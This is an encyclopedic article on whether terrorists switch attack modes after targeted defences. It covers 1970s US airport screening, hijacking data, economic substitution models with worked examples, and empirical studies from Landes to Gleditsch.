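# Substitution among terrorist attack modes after targeted countermeasures

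## The countermeasures of the 1970s and the question they raised

Substitution among terrorist attack modes is a switch from one kind of attack to another after a defence makes the first kind harder. For example, a government that puts metal detectors in its airports may stop hijackings but then face more kidnappings. Whether attackers switch determines whether the defence has made people safer overall or only changed how they are harmed. *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11* (Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2019) defines terrorism as the use or threat of violence against noncombatants by individuals or subnational groups to achieve a political objective and intimidate an audience wider than the immediate victims.

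Two American programmes of the 1970s are the main test cases for substitution. US airlines began screening every passenger in January 1973, and the United States began giving its embassies stronger protection in October 1976. Hijackings fell after 1973 while some other types of attack rose, and researchers have long disagreed about how far the fall in hijackings caused the rise in other attacks.

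### The hijacking wave

The first recorded hijacking of a US airliner took place on 1 May 1961, when a hijacker diverted a Miami to Key West flight to Cuba. The economist Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, counted eight US cases up to the end of 1967, 124 from 1968 to 1972, and one in 1973. Another 174 hijackings took place outside the United States from 1968 to 1972. These figures include failed attempts and exclude private aircraft.

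Other published totals differ, mostly because they draw the boundary elsewhere. In the Federal Aviation Administration's *Hijacking Statistics* (1975), the yearly figures for 1968 to 1972 add up to 124 if the hijacker boarded a US airliner in an American city, to 134 for US airlines anywhere in the world, and to 147 with private aircraft. (The Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA, regulates civil aviation in the United States.)

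Hijacking was easy to attempt. The journalist Koerner reports in *The Year of the Skyjacker* that as late as 1972 travellers could walk from the kerb to the gate without showing a boarding pass, and that very few passed through a metal detector.

Most of the hijackers were not terrorists. Until 1972 their most common aim was free passage to Cuba, sometimes for political reasons and sometimes to escape prosecution at home. By Landes's figures, 96 per cent of hijackers in 1969 tried to get there. The share fell to 73, 64 and 25 per cent over the next three years, as news spread of how Cuba treated hijackers, some of it from hijackers who had returned voluntarily.

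Hijackers who demanded ransom came later. In November 1971 a man using the name D. B. Cooper collected a $200,000 ransom and parachuted from a Northwest airliner. He has never been found. Seventeen others tried the same thing, demanding over $300,000 on average, and all of them died or were arrested. The Boeing 727 and the DC-9, the only types from which hijackers had jumped, were then modified so that their rear doors stayed shut in flight. Some hijackers in every group were mentally ill. Of about 72 adult offenders caught between 1961 and 1976, 17 were sent to mental institutions.

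Terrorists were a small minority of hijackers, at least on flights from American airports. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) classes a hijacking as terrorist when the hijackers use or threaten force to attain a political, economic, religious or social goal through fear, coercion or intimidation. It lists only five such cases of US origin up to 1985. The worldwide share is larger. *A Situational Model for Distinguishing Terrorist and Non-Terrorist Aerial Hijackings, 1948–2007* (Fahey, LaFree and colleagues, 2011) classes 122 of 1,019 hijackings as terrorist, and reserves "extortion" for people who wanted the money for themselves. The classes can overlap. In the 2005 data, a Southern Airways hijacking of November 1972 counts as terrorism, extortion and a flight to Cuba, since the hijackers made political demands, asked for a ransom and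 flew to Havana.

These different motives affect whether a hijacker would switch to another kind of attack. A fugitive who wants to reach Havana has no use for a car bomb, but a group that wants publicity or the release of its prisoners can kidnap an ambassador instead. A steep fall in the total number of hijackings may therefore be poor evidence of what terrorists did next.

### The measures and their dates

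The 1973 screening order followed three years of partial measures. In *The Government's Response to Hijacking*, Davis (1973), the assistant secretary of transportation responsible for the programme, traced it to a voluntary scheme of October 1969. Hijackers were already failing more often before universal screening began. In 1969, 33 of 40 attempts succeeded, compared with 10 of 31 in 1972.

| Date | Measure |
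|---|---|
| October 1969 | The FAA starts a voluntary programme with the airlines |
| September 1970 | President Nixon announces armed marshals on selected flights (about 1,200 at their peak) |
| October 1970 | Cuba makes hijacking a crime |
| January 1972 | The FAA orders tighter screening, by behavioural profile, magnetometer, identity check or physical search |
| August 1972 | Airlines must search passengers who fit the profile before they board |
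| 5 January 1973 | Airlines must screen all passengers and inspect everything they carry on |
| 15 February 1973 | The United States and Cuba agree to return hijackers or try them |
| 16 February 1973 | Airports must post armed police at passenger checkpoints |
| October 1976 | Stronger protection of US embassies begins |

Two violent hijackings in the autumn of 1972 prompted the change from selective to universal screening. In late October four men wanted for murder and bank robbery shot their way onto an Eastern Airlines plane in Houston, killed an airline employee and flew to Cuba. Twelve days later three more wanted men carried guns unnoticed onto the Southern Airways jet, seized it, wounded the copilot and collected about $2 million during a 29-hour journey with five stops. The government concluded, Davis explained, that it needed both better screening and armed officers at the gate.

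Under the new rules, each passenger went through an electronic weapons detector. If it detected metal that the passenger could not explain, the airline had to refuse boarding unless the passenger agreed to a pat-down. At airports without a detector, every passenger had to consent to a search.

An association of airport operators sued over the police rule because the FAA had skipped the usual period for public comment, and a judge suspended the rule the day before it was due to take effect. The United States District Court for the District of Columbia then let the rule go ahead in *Airport Operators Council International v. Shaffer* (1973). The court found that 26 hijackings had occurred during the nine months of consultation over an earlier set of rules.

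The agreement with Cuba dealt with hijackers after they landed. The *Memorandum of Understanding on Hijacking of Aircraft and Vessels and Other Offenses* (1973), in the United Nations Treaty Series, obliged each country to send hijackers back or try them for the offence with the severest penalty. It allowed leniency for people who fled imminent death for strictly political reasons, provided they had hurt nobody and extorted nothing. Cuba had offered to negotiate after the latest hijackings. *Hijacking Agreement with Cuba* (Vallimarescu, 1973), a White House memorandum, described the perpetrators of those hijackings as clearly criminal.

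All three measures of 1973 took effect within six weeks of each other, so it is very hard to credit a later fall in hijackings to any one of them. Sources also disagree on the dates. Dugan and colleagues give 3 February for the agreement and 5 February for the police rule, but both dates are too early according to the treaty text and the court record.

Airport screening blocked one kind of attack wherever US airlines boarded passengers in the United States, whereas the embassy programme protected one class of target against several kinds of attack. These targets were abroad because that was where most of the attacks happened. State Department figures in Sandler's *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (2003) show 164 attacks on US interests in 1976, out of 457 international incidents, and relatively few incidents of this type took place on American soil.

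### Terms for what a defence can do

An *attack mode* is a kind of attack, such as hijacking, kidnapping, assassination or bombing. The men on the Southern Airways jet used hijacking. If they had hidden explosives in its hold instead, the mode would have been bombing. A *targeted countermeasure* makes one attack mode harder to use, or one class of target harder to attack, and leaves the others as they were. It is often *target hardening*, which is physical or procedural protection such as a detector at a boarding gate or a wall around an embassy. Real measures rarely fit the definition exactly. For example, the staff who searched hand luggage in 1973 looked for explosives as well as guns, so they also made it harder to carry a bomb into the cabin.

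The *own effect* of a countermeasure is the change it causes in the attack mode it guards against or the target it protects. A *cross effect* is a change it causes in any other mode, target or place. If, for example, screening leads to twenty fewer hijackings and five more kidnappings a year, the drop in hijackings is its own effect and the rise in kidnappings is a cross effect.

*Displacement* is any shift in attacks caused by a countermeasure. A group that planned to hijack an airliner in New York but now faces a metal detector at the gate might instead kidnap the airline's chairman (displacement by mode), seize a private plane with unscreened passengers (by target), board an airliner in a country without detectors (by place), or wait until the guards grow careless (by time). One attack can combine several of these. *Substitution* refers only to displacement by mode, such as the switch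 from hijacking to kidnapping.

Gaibulloev and Sandler note that stronger defences in the United States and other rich countries after the attacks of 11 September 2001 may have shifted planned attacks to less secure countries. Sandler points out that a government that deflects attacks abroad may still see its own citizens hit there, in places where it has little say over security.

Cross effects can also be beneficial. Two modes are *complements* if suppressing one also lowers the other. For instance, if a group's bombings make its telephone threats believable, it will have less reason to make those threats once it can no longer bomb. Sandler applies the related word "complementary" to the anthrax letters posted in the United States soon after 11 September 2001, because the letters and the hijackings together caused more fear than either would have alone. *Diffusion of benefits* is broader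 and covers any fall in attacks that the countermeasure did not target, whatever the reason. For example, police at a checkpoint may scare off a man who came to leave a bomb in the departure hall.

*Total harm* is the sum of the damage from all attacks. If a defence prevents ten hijackings in which nobody would have died and leads to one bombing that kills thirty people, there are fewer attacks but almost certainly more total harm.

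### What the databases count and leave out

Researchers can detect substitution only if their data cover both the attacks that stopped and those that replaced them. Much of the evidence covers only *transnational terrorism*, which involves more than one country through its perpetrators, victims, targets or location. Enders, Sandler and Gaibulloev (2010), in *Domestic Versus Transnational Terrorism*, class the 2010 suicide bombings on the Moscow underground as domestic because the bombers were Chechens from within the Russian Federation. The seizure of a Moscow theatre by Chechen rebels in 2002 was transnational because about 75 of the hostages were foreigners.

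The older of the two main databases is ITERATE, short for International Terrorism: Attributes of Terrorist Events. It draws on press and broadcast reports from around the world, begins in 1968 and distinguishes 25 attack modes. It leaves out domestic terrorism, attacks connected with declared wars or major military interventions, and guerrilla attacks on an occupying army. Leaving out domestic terrorism can make a countermeasure look more effective than it was. If a group stops hijacking foreign airliners and starts bombing ministries in its own capital, ITERATE shows fewer hijackings but omits the bombings that replaced them.

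The Global Terrorism Database (GTD) covers domestic and transnational attacks from 1970 onward. Researchers at the University of Maryland built it on the files of a private security firm, Pinkerton Global Intelligence Services. The GTD does not label incidents as domestic or transnational, so Enders and colleagues sorted 66,383 of them using clues such as the victims' nationality and the type of target. They classified 46,413 as domestic and 12,862 as transnational, and could not classify the other 7,108.

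The database is especially weak for the 1970s. It starts only three years before universal screening and misses the 1969 peak in American hijackings. It has only eight attack modes and groups the seizure of an airliner with that of a bus, train or ship. Yearly totals climb quickly from 1970 into the early 1980s, possibly because the firm hired more coders, and Enders and colleagues judge that the database undercounts transnational attacks for much of the 1970s. An apparent rise in bombings after 1973 could therefore come partly from better record-keeping. The database also lacks detailed records for 1993, which were lost when the box holding them fell off a truck, and its coding rules changed in 1998.

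Dugan and colleagues explain that the FAA's hijacking data include a hijacker only once he has passed the airline's security gate. The data therefore do not count an armed man whom guards stopped at the detector after January 1973 as an attempted hijacking.

To judge whether a countermeasure reduced total harm, researchers have to answer several questions in order. Where would attackers be likely to turn if the protected mode became harder to use? Did attacks on the protected mode or target fall, and did the countermeasure cause the fall? What happened to other modes, other targets and other countries? How much did total harm change? A government can then use the answers to decide which defences to buy.

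## Predicting where attackers will turn when one mode becomes harder

Economists treat a terrorist group much as they would a household or a firm. The group has limited money, people and time, and it divides them among attack modes to best serve its cause. If one type of attack requires more resources, a rational group moves to similar types, according to *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, a University of Alabama article on the economist Walter Enders's work.

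An attack requires people and planning as well as money. If guards using metal detectors catch half of the hijackers at the gate, the group needs about twice as many people and twice as much planning for each hijacking that succeeds.

### The budget model

Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, describe a group that divides its resources between two countries. Each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before, so the group spreads its effort until the last unit achieves the same in both countries. If country A improves its defences, effort there achieves less, and the group moves some of it to country B until the last units are equally effective again. The same reasoning applies to a group dividing its effort between two attack modes.

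In this version, a defence always pushes effort elsewhere. This result depends on the assumption that the group's payoff is the sum of what it gains in each country, so that an attack in A does not change the value of an attack in B. Without that assumption, a defence against one mode can also reduce the use of another. Enders and Sandler (1995) note in *Terrorism* that models of how groups choose attacks allow for complements as well as substitutes.

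A small example shows what decides the outcome. Suppose a group has a budget of 120. Hijackings and kidnappings cost 10 each, and it mounts six of each. Screening then doubles the price of a hijacking to 20. The group's response depends on how readily it accepts a kidnapping in place of a hijacking. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *s*, which is roughly the percentage rise in the ratio of kidnappings to hijackings when the relative price of a hijacking rises by 1 per cent. If *s* is constant, and the group mounts equal numbers at equal prices, then:

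kidnappings ÷ hijackings = (price of a hijacking ÷ price of a kidnapping)ˢ

After the price of a hijacking doubles to 20, the group mounts 2ˢ kidnappings for every hijacking. Its budget is still 120, so 20 × hijackings + 10 × kidnappings = 120. The group therefore mounts 12 ÷ (2 + 2ˢ) hijackings.

| *s* | Hijackings | Kidnappings | All attacks | Spent on hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening (any *s*) | 6 | 6 | 12 | 60 |
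| 0.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 70 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 60 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 40 |
| Perfect substitutes | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

Kidnappings rise only if *s* is above 1, and the last column shows why. When *s* is exactly 1, the group still spends 60 on hijacking, which now buys three attacks instead of six, and the other 60 still buys six kidnappings. When *s* is above 1, the group spends less on hijacking and more on kidnapping. When *s* is below 1, kidnapping is such a poor replacement that the group spends more on hijacking than before, leaving less for kidnapping, so both kinds of attack fall and the two modes behave as complements.

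Evaluators who count only hijackings can also overestimate the benefit of screening. In the table, hijackings fall by 2.5 when *s* is 0.5 and by six when the modes are perfect substitutes. The more easily a group can switch modes, the more screening reduces hijackings and the less it reduces the total number of attacks. With perfect substitutes, screening ends hijacking but prevents no attacks overall. Even when the number of attacks falls, total harm may not.

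Real groups have more than two modes to choose from, which makes switching harder to detect. If a group with the same budget and *s* at 2 starts with three attacks in each of four modes, doubling the price of one mode cuts attacks in that mode from 3 to about 0.9 and raises each of the others from 3 to about 3.4. A rise that small could easily disappear in ordinary year-to-year variation.

### Costlier attacks and poorer groups

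Doubling the price of a hijacking makes hijackings more expensive relative to kidnappings, and it also reduces what the group can afford overall. Its old programme of six hijackings and six kidnappings would now cost 180, but its budget is only 120.

If a sponsor gave the group the missing 60, then with *s* at 0.5 it would mount about 5.3 hijackings and 7.5 kidnappings. The change in relative price therefore raises kidnappings from 6 to 7.5, even for a group that finds switching hard. Economists call this the substitution effect. Without the sponsor's money, kidnappings fall from 7.5 to 5, which is the income effect. Kidnappings rise overall only if the substitution effect is larger than the income effect.

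If a government cuts a group's resources without changing what each attack requires, only the income effect operates. For example, if the police seize a third of the budget, the group mounts four hijackings and four kidnappings, whatever the value of *s*. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler call such measures "proactive". They include capturing members, destroying training camps and infiltrating a group, and in Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's model they reduce attacks in both countries. Sandler also expects them to reduce attacks of every mode. The prediction holds only if the group ends up with fewer resources. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler warn that heavy-handed operations can attract recruits, and a group that gains members can mount more attacks of every kind.

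The income effect can also undermine a concession. If a government makes peaceful politics less resource-intensive for a group, for example by legalising its party, the group has a reason to campaign instead of bombing. But it also has resources left over, and may use some of them for bombings. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler point out that concessions reduce terrorism only if the substitution effect is larger than the income effect.

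Many defences make a mode of attack harder and also reduce a group's resources. In 1973, American airports had to post armed police at their checkpoints. This made hijacking harder, and whenever the police arrested a hijacker, his group also lost a member. If hijackings and kidnappings both fall after such a measure, the two modes may be complements, or the group may simply have lost people. Analysts cannot tell which explanation is right from attack counts alone.

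### Why criminologists expect less switching

Criminologists are more optimistic about targeted defences. Their view comes from situational crime prevention, which Clarke explains in *Situational Crime Prevention*. This approach starts with the circumstances behind a specific kind of crime and changes the surroundings to reduce the opportunity for it. Clarke and Newman (2006) applied it to terrorism in *Outsmarting the Terrorists*.

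Clarke and Newman agree with the economists that terrorists choose rationally, but they think a group has fewer workable alternatives than the budget model suggests. *Situational Crime Prevention and Terrorism* (Freilich, Gruenewald and Mandala, 2019) summarises their view that an attack depends on targets, weapons, tools (such as vehicles or false papers) and conditions that make it easier (such as lax border controls). Different attacks need different combinations of these, so Clarke and Newman argue in *Situational Crime Prevention and the Control of Terrorism* (2007) that analysts should examine the opportunities for each form of attack separately. For example, someone who can get a pistol past an airline clerk may not know how to build a bomb or hide a hostage for six weeks.

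The budget model can account for this objection by including a set-up cost. Suppose a group that has only ever hijacked has a yearly budget of 120, enough for 12 hijackings until screening cuts that to six. Kidnappings would serve it equally well and cost only 10 each, but it would first have to spend 70 on safe houses, surveillance and training. It could then afford only five kidnappings in the first year, so a group that plans one year ahead will keep hijacking. A group that expects to last three years will switch, because over that time it can afford 29 kidnappings but only 18 hijackings. Lack of skill may therefore stop short-lived groups from switching while barely slowing established ones.

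In *Policing Terrorism*, a guide for police chiefs from the US Justice Department's COPS Office, Newman and Clarke (2008) tell readers not to be put off by "displacement doomsters". They write that studies of ordinary crime find displacement in a minority of cases. For terrorism they rely on hijacking figures. American hijackings fell from an average of 27.0 a year in 1971–1972 to 9.4 in 1973–1985. Over the same periods, hijackings elsewhere fell from 33.0 to 22.7 a year, and bombings of aircraft worldwide fell from 4.5 to 2.3. Newman and Clarke conclude that hijackers neither moved abroad nor took to bombing planes.

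The guide's figures are weak evidence against substitution, because screening had made both of those alternatives harder too. Sandler notes that airports around the world installed detectors soon after American ones, and the searches of hand luggage also covered explosives. Bombing a plane also gives a group no hostages to bargain with. The figures omit kidnapping, which is a much closer substitute, and economists who counted kidnappings and similar attacks found that these rose.

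Newman and Clarke also argue that terrorists can be attached to a particular target. After a truck bomb failed to destroy the World Trade Center in 1993, terrorists attacked it again in 2001 with airliners instead of picking an easier building, perhaps because the towers were so famous and perhaps because the terrorists had already done so much reconnaissance. This is fair evidence that attackers don't always move to softer targets, but they did change their mode from bombing to hijacking, and killed far more people.

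The COPS Office guide treats adaptation, in which attackers learn over time to defeat a defence, as a more serious problem than displacement. One of its examples is a plot to blow up aircraft bound for the United States with liquid explosives, at a time when passengers could freely carry liquids on board. Sandler gives earlier examples, in which hijackers replaced metal guns with plastic ones and hand grenades with bottles of flammable liquid, neither of which set off a detector. In the budget model, adaptation reduces the resources needed for a hijacking, so hijackings recover and any rise in kidnappings should fade.

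More than 60 works on situational prevention and terrorism appeared in the decade after *Outsmarting the Terrorists*. Freilich and colleagues reviewed this literature and found much support for the approach, but listed displacement and adaptation among the subjects that need more study.

### What to check before the defence takes effect

No single value of *s* fits every group or every pair of modes, so an evaluator has to judge how close the alternatives are. It is much better to do this before the defence takes effect. A few of the 25 attack modes in ITERATE will become more common by chance after any given date, and an evaluator who waits could simply pick those as the likely replacements.

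The most important check is whether the two modes serve the same aims. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler expect hijacking and kidnapping to be substitutes because both can bring ransom, the release of prisoners and wide publicity. A bombing also brings publicity, but it provides no hostages to exchange for money or prisoners.

Skills and equipment determine how hard the switch would be. Hijackers have to control a cabin for some hours, whereas kidnappers must follow their victim, hide him for days or weeks, and negotiate without revealing where they are. This is a serious obstacle for a lone hijacker, but less so for an organisation with safe houses. The equipment carries over more easily than the skills. A metal detector keeps a pistol off the plane, but the group can still use it to stop an ambassador's car. To switch to bombing, the group would need explosives and someone who can handle them.

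A group that depends on sympathisers for money and recruits also has to use tactics they will accept. Sympathisers who approve of seizing a diplomat may be appalled by a bomb in a market, which would make the bomb a poor substitute however cheap it is.

### Suicide attacks and Palestinian politics

The budget model assumes that groups change tactics mainly because some tactics become harder or easier to carry out. *The strategic calculus of terrorism* (Clauset, Heger and colleagues, 2010) tested this on 3,017 attacks in Israel and the Palestinian territories between 1968 and June 2006. About four fifths came after the second intifada, a Palestinian uprising, began in September 2000. The researchers compared monthly counts of suicide and other attacks with the Israeli government's reports of its own operations, and with opinion polls on the Palestinian factions.

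Until the end of 2003, Israeli operations tended to follow suicide attacks by about a month, but the Palestinian groups did not appear to respond directly to the operations. From January 2004 the link disappeared. The correlation between monthly changes in the two series shrank in absolute value from 0.47 to 0.21, which is not statistically significant. Suicide attacks fell from 3.0 to 1.1 a month while Israeli operations rose from 2.2 to 4.2. Other kinds of attack surged, peaking at more than 100 in late 2004 and again in mid-2005.

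Clauset and colleagues find it plausible that the groups turned to other weapons in this period because suicide bombing became harder as Israel built its security barrier and killed bomb-makers and organisers. But they find no other plausible case of substitution in their data and judge the overall evidence for it "not very strong".

They think Palestinian politics explains the peaks better. The first peak came just before the January 2005 presidential election, which was the first in almost ten years. Hamas, the Islamist movement behind most of the attacks at the time, boycotted it and may have wanted to show its strength another way. The second peak came as Israel prepared to evacuate 25 settlements, and Hamas fired rockets and mortars at about half of them. Hamas carried out almost no attacks around the 2006 legislative election, which it did contest.

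Competition between groups mattered too. Fatah, the largest faction, had long condemned suicide bombing. Its support fell from 48 per cent in 1996 to below 30 per cent in 2001, while support for Hamas rose to almost 20 per cent. Approval of suicide attacks among Palestinians rose from about 30 per cent in the 1990s to more than 60 per cent. Fatah then began carrying out suicide attacks in the winter of 2001–2002. Clauset and colleagues believe it was trying to win back supporters from Hamas. They suggest that it started about nine months later than Hamas partly because it had to acquire the expertise, which fits the criminologists' point about skills. Two smaller groups also carried out suicide attacks but gained no significant support.

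The political explanation also has a weakness, because it is easy to fit to the attacks after the event. Palestinians voted in December 2004, January 2005 and May 2005, so almost any peak in those months would have fallen close to an election, and no peak preceded the May vote. The explanation also does not rule out substitution, since Israeli measures could have kept suicide attacks low while the political calendar determined when groups fired rockets. But the case shows that a mode's value to a group can change at the same time as how hard it is to carry out, and an analyst using a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute both changes to the defence.

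### Terrorism and civil war

In *A transformation of political violence?*, Gleditsch, Polo and Ruggeri (2026) tested for substitution on a much larger scale. Some writers claim that terrorism has been replacing civil war, as armed groups give up fighting soldiers and attack civilians instead. Gleditsch and colleagues call this strict substitution if a group uses only one of the two tactics, like the group in the worked example that ends up with no hijackings and 12 kidnappings.

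One study combined the Global Terrorism Database for 1970–2020 with Uppsala University's records of civil wars, which count a conflict once it causes at least 25 battle deaths in a year. Terrorism did not grow mainly in countries at peace, as it should have if it were replacing civil war. Countries with a civil war have accounted for more than half of all attacks in most years since the 1980s, and for over 80 per cent since the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Attacks in other countries did not increase notably after the mid-2000s. Terrorism also declined after civil wars ended, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fighters simply change tactics.

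For the years up to 2011, Gleditsch and colleagues could also match individual armed groups across the two sources, counting each group once for every year it was active. In just over 45 per cent of these cases, the group fought government forces and carried out no recorded terrorist attacks. In almost 20 per cent, it did the reverse. In the remaining cases, roughly a third, the group did both, and among these, groups that fought more also tended to carry out more terrorist attacks.

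Gleditsch and colleagues see this as a sign that the two tactics are complements. While fighting a conventional war in the north of Sri Lanka, the Tamil Tigers also sent suicide bombers to the capital, which forced the government to divert effort from the front. However, both kinds of violence may rise when a war intensifies, even if neither helps the other, and Gleditsch and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Groups used only one tactic in nearly two thirds of cases. Many of them may never have been able to use both, so this does not necessarily mean that they had switched.

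The study tests the effects of airport screening only indirectly. Open warfare and terrorism differ from each other far more than hijacking and kidnapping do, and the study does not examine a measure with a known start date that made either one harder. The main result is also compatible with partial substitution. In the worked example, a group with *s* at 2 switches substantially but still mounts two hijackings.

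Other results in the study suggest that partial switching does occur. Weaker rebels carry out more terrorist attacks, and rebel forces went from averaging more than a fifth the size of government forces before 2001 to less than a tenth afterwards. Gleditsch and colleagues estimate that this fall in relative strength alone would have added about 300 attacks between 2000 and 2011. They also cite earlier research which found that rebels became more likely to launch terrorist attacks after battlefield losses.

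## Measuring whether metal detectors reduced hijackings

Nobody can observe how many hijackings would have happened in 1973 without metal detectors, so researchers estimate the number. They project the pattern from the years before metal detectors forward and compare the projection with the actual number. The difference is the estimated effect of metal detectors on hijackings.

The estimated reduction depends on whether one counts all attempted hijackings or only successful ones. Minor (1975), in *Skyjacking Crime Control Models*, tabulated the FAA's figures for all US aircraft, including private ones. There were 27 attempts in 1970, 27 in 1971 and 31 in 1972. If attempts had stayed at their average level, there would have been about 28 in 1973. There were two, which suggests that the new measures prevented about 26 attempts. Successful hijackings, however, were already falling, from 18 in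 1970 to 12 in 1971 and 10 in 1972. If they had kept falling at the same rate, there would have been about seven in 1973. There was one, so by this count the measures prevented about six.

Minor attributes the earlier fall in successful hijackings to airlines and police becoming more willing to resist. The share of attempts in which someone caught or killed the hijacker partway through rose from 3 per cent in 1969 to 45 per cent in 1972.

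### A forecast from the years before 1973

Landes tried to explain the pattern of hijackings before 1973 instead of extrapolating it. He assumed that potential hijackers weigh the likely gain against the risk of capture, prison and death, so hijackings should become rarer when police catch a larger share of hijackers. The raw figures fit this. Police caught 80 per cent of hijackers within a year in 1961–1965, 15 per cent in 1968, 60 per cent in 1972 and all of them from 1973 to 1976.

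Landes first counted hijackings in each quarter, which gave him more than 60 observations instead of 16 annual ones. His main explanatory variable was the probability of apprehension, meaning the chance that police catch a hijacker within a year. About half the quarters had no hijackings, so he could not calculate this probability for them. Dropping those quarters would have lost the evidence from the quietest periods, so he filled the gaps with predictions from a second regression. He also used the probability from earlier quarters, because a wave of hijackings can make airport staff more alert and so raise the capture rate.

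His second method used the number of days between successive hijackings, across 143 incidents. If the chance of a hijacking on any day is 1 per cent, the average wait is 100 days, so longer gaps mean a lower risk. This method needs no invented capture rates, since every observation involves real hijackers. Its weakness is that a year with almost no hijackings adds almost no observations, even though such years are the best evidence that deterrence works. Landes also counted the flights between hijackings, to allow for growth in air traffic. With both methods, hijackings became significantly less frequent when capture and imprisonment were more likely and sentences were longer.

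Landes refitted his equations using only data up to the end of 1972. The results hardly changed, so they did not depend on the collapse in hijackings the following year. He then used the refitted equations to estimate how many hijackings would have occurred between January 1973 and September 1976 if airlines had not screened every passenger and the probability of apprehension had stayed at 0.81, his figure for 1972. His estimate was 41 to 60 more hijackings than the 11 that occurred, or about three or four more each quarter.

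His summary and the abstract of an earlier working paper, *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976* (Landes, 1977), both give the upper figure as 67. This is probably an error, because his cost figures are consistent only with 60.

The uncertainty is wider than the range of 41 to 60, which reflects only the differences between Landes's equations. The forecast also depends on the capture rate. If Landes had used the 1972 rate of 60 per cent instead of 81 per cent, he would have predicted more hijackings and credited the new measures with preventing more. His method also counts any decline in hijacking after 1972 that had other causes as an effect of security.

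### Whether hijacking was a passing fad

More than three quarters of the world's hijackings between 1961 and 1976 took place from 1968 to 1972. Some observers concluded that hijacking was a fad that would have died out even without metal detectors.

To test this, Landes used the number of hijackings outside the United States as a measure of the fad's strength. When he added it to his equations, the estimated effect of capture barely changed. Halving the fad in the peak years, from 174 foreign hijackings to 87, would have prevented 19 to 23 American hijackings (15 to 19 per cent). Raising the average probability of capture from 0.45 to 0.8 would have prevented 68 to 78 (55 to 63 per cent).

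He then reversed the test and tried to explain foreign hijackings with American capture rates and sentences. If American hijackings had fallen only because the fad was fading as captures rose, foreign hijackings should also have fallen as American captures rose. None of the American deterrence variables had a significant effect on foreign hijackings.

The timing also counts against the idea that hijackings fell because a worldwide fad ended. By Minor's figures, attempts on American aircraft fell from 31 in 1972 to two in 1973, while attempts on foreign aircraft fell from 31 to 20. This reduced the American share of the world total from 50 to 9 per cent. A worldwide fad would be unlikely to end so suddenly in one country in the same year that country began screening all passengers.

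Foreign hijackings are an imperfect measure of a fad. Other countries were tightening their own security, so some of the decline that Landes attributes to a fading fad may be due to deterrence. His test could also miss a purely American fad. Robert Holden (1986), whose work Dugan and colleagues summarise, found that American hijackers did not respond to hijackings abroad but did copy each other. In the United States, each successful hijacking for transport led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, and each successful hijacking for extortion led to an average of two. Failed hijackings did not lead to further attempts.

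If Holden is right, the fad and deterrence explanations can both be true. A checkpoint that stops one successful extortion also prevents the two attempts that success would have inspired, so good security could have ended the fad.

### The cost of each hijacking prevented

Airlines and airports spent $71.56 million on screening in 1974, the only year for which Landes had figures. He assumed the same real cost in the other years, added what the government spent on detectors, and subtracted what it saved on air marshals and other security staff. The net cost up to September 1976 was $194.24 million in 1974 dollars, or between $3.24 million and $4.74 million per hijacking deterred, depending on whether 60 or 41 were deterred.

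This calculation treats the whole reduction as an effect of screening, but some would-be hijackers may have given up because police had become better at catching hijackers during or after the crime. To separate the two effects, Landes reran his forecast with the actual capture rates from 1973 onwards. About 55 per cent of the reduction remained, which he attributed to the searches before boarding.

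If the agreement with Cuba caused the rest of the decline in hijackings, the cost per hijacking that screening deterred rises to between $4.74 million and $9.25 million. At the top figure, screening prevented only 21 hijackings. Landes thought this assumption gave the agreement too much credit, because only a quarter of hijackers were still trying to reach Cuba in 1972. Screening also made capture easier, since a hijacker who had passed through a detector was probably unarmed and his threats were less believable.

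He called the costs "enormous". Screening cost about 26 cents per passenger. For it to be worthwhile, the harm to the average passenger on a hijacked plane would have had to be equivalent to a loss of $76,718 to $219,221. This calculation leaves out the time passengers spent queuing, and including it would make screening look worse.

### Counting hijackers at the airport

Officials tried a more direct method by counting the people airport staff had stopped. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Effectiveness of the Civil Aviation Security Program* (1976), a report to Congress, lists 15 "possible hijackings prevented" in the second half of 1975. That is about two or three times as many as Landes's forecast implies for half a year.

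The descriptions of the 15 cases suggest this count is a poor guide to what the detectors achieved. Staff found a weapon with a detector or by searching a bag in only five of them. Most of the others involved people who had got past the checkpoint or never went near it, for example by climbing a wall or jumping from an observation deck. One man ran through an emergency exit with six knives and 50 rounds of ammunition and said God had told him to board an aircraft. In six cases the suspect was already a mental patient or ended up in hospital.

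Some of these people might never have hijacked anything. The count also leaves out everyone who stayed at home because of the detectors. By 1984 the Federal Aviation Administration had acknowledged that the number of crimes prevented or deterred "cannot be determined with certainty".

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Airport Security Lacking*, a congressional report credited screening since 1973 with finding more than 30,000 firearms and possibly averting more than 100 hijackings. If both figures are roughly right, only about one gun in 300 belonged to a would-be hijacker, so the number of weapons confiscated does not measure the number of attacks prevented.

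### Terrorist and non-terrorist hijackers

Dugan and colleagues examined 826 hijacking attempts around the world between 1947 and 1985, using what statisticians call a hazard model. The hazard is roughly the chance that the next attempt happens today, given that it has not happened yet. In their model:

hazard = baseline × exp(β₁ × policies + β₂ × motive + β₃ × context)

The baseline hazard depends only on the number of days since the last attempt. Each policy variable equals 1 if the policy was in force at the last attempt and 0 otherwise. The context variables include the year, where the flight began and how many recent hijackings had succeeded. A coefficient of β multiplies the hazard by exp(β), so a negative coefficient means longer gaps between attempts.

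The coefficient for metal detectors is −0.949, and exp(−0.949) is 0.39. The hazard was therefore about 61 per cent lower after the detectors arrived.

| Attempts | Number | Coefficient | Standard error | Change in hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 826 | −0.949 | 0.166 | −61% |
| From US airports | 265 | −1.598 | 0.371 | −80% |
| From other countries | 556 | −0.653 | 0.204 | −48% |
| Diverted to Cuba | 272 | −0.967 | 0.434 | −62% |
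| Non-terrorist | 700 | −0.996 | 0.184 | −63% |
| Terrorist | 123 | −0.644 | 0.410 | −47% (not significant) |

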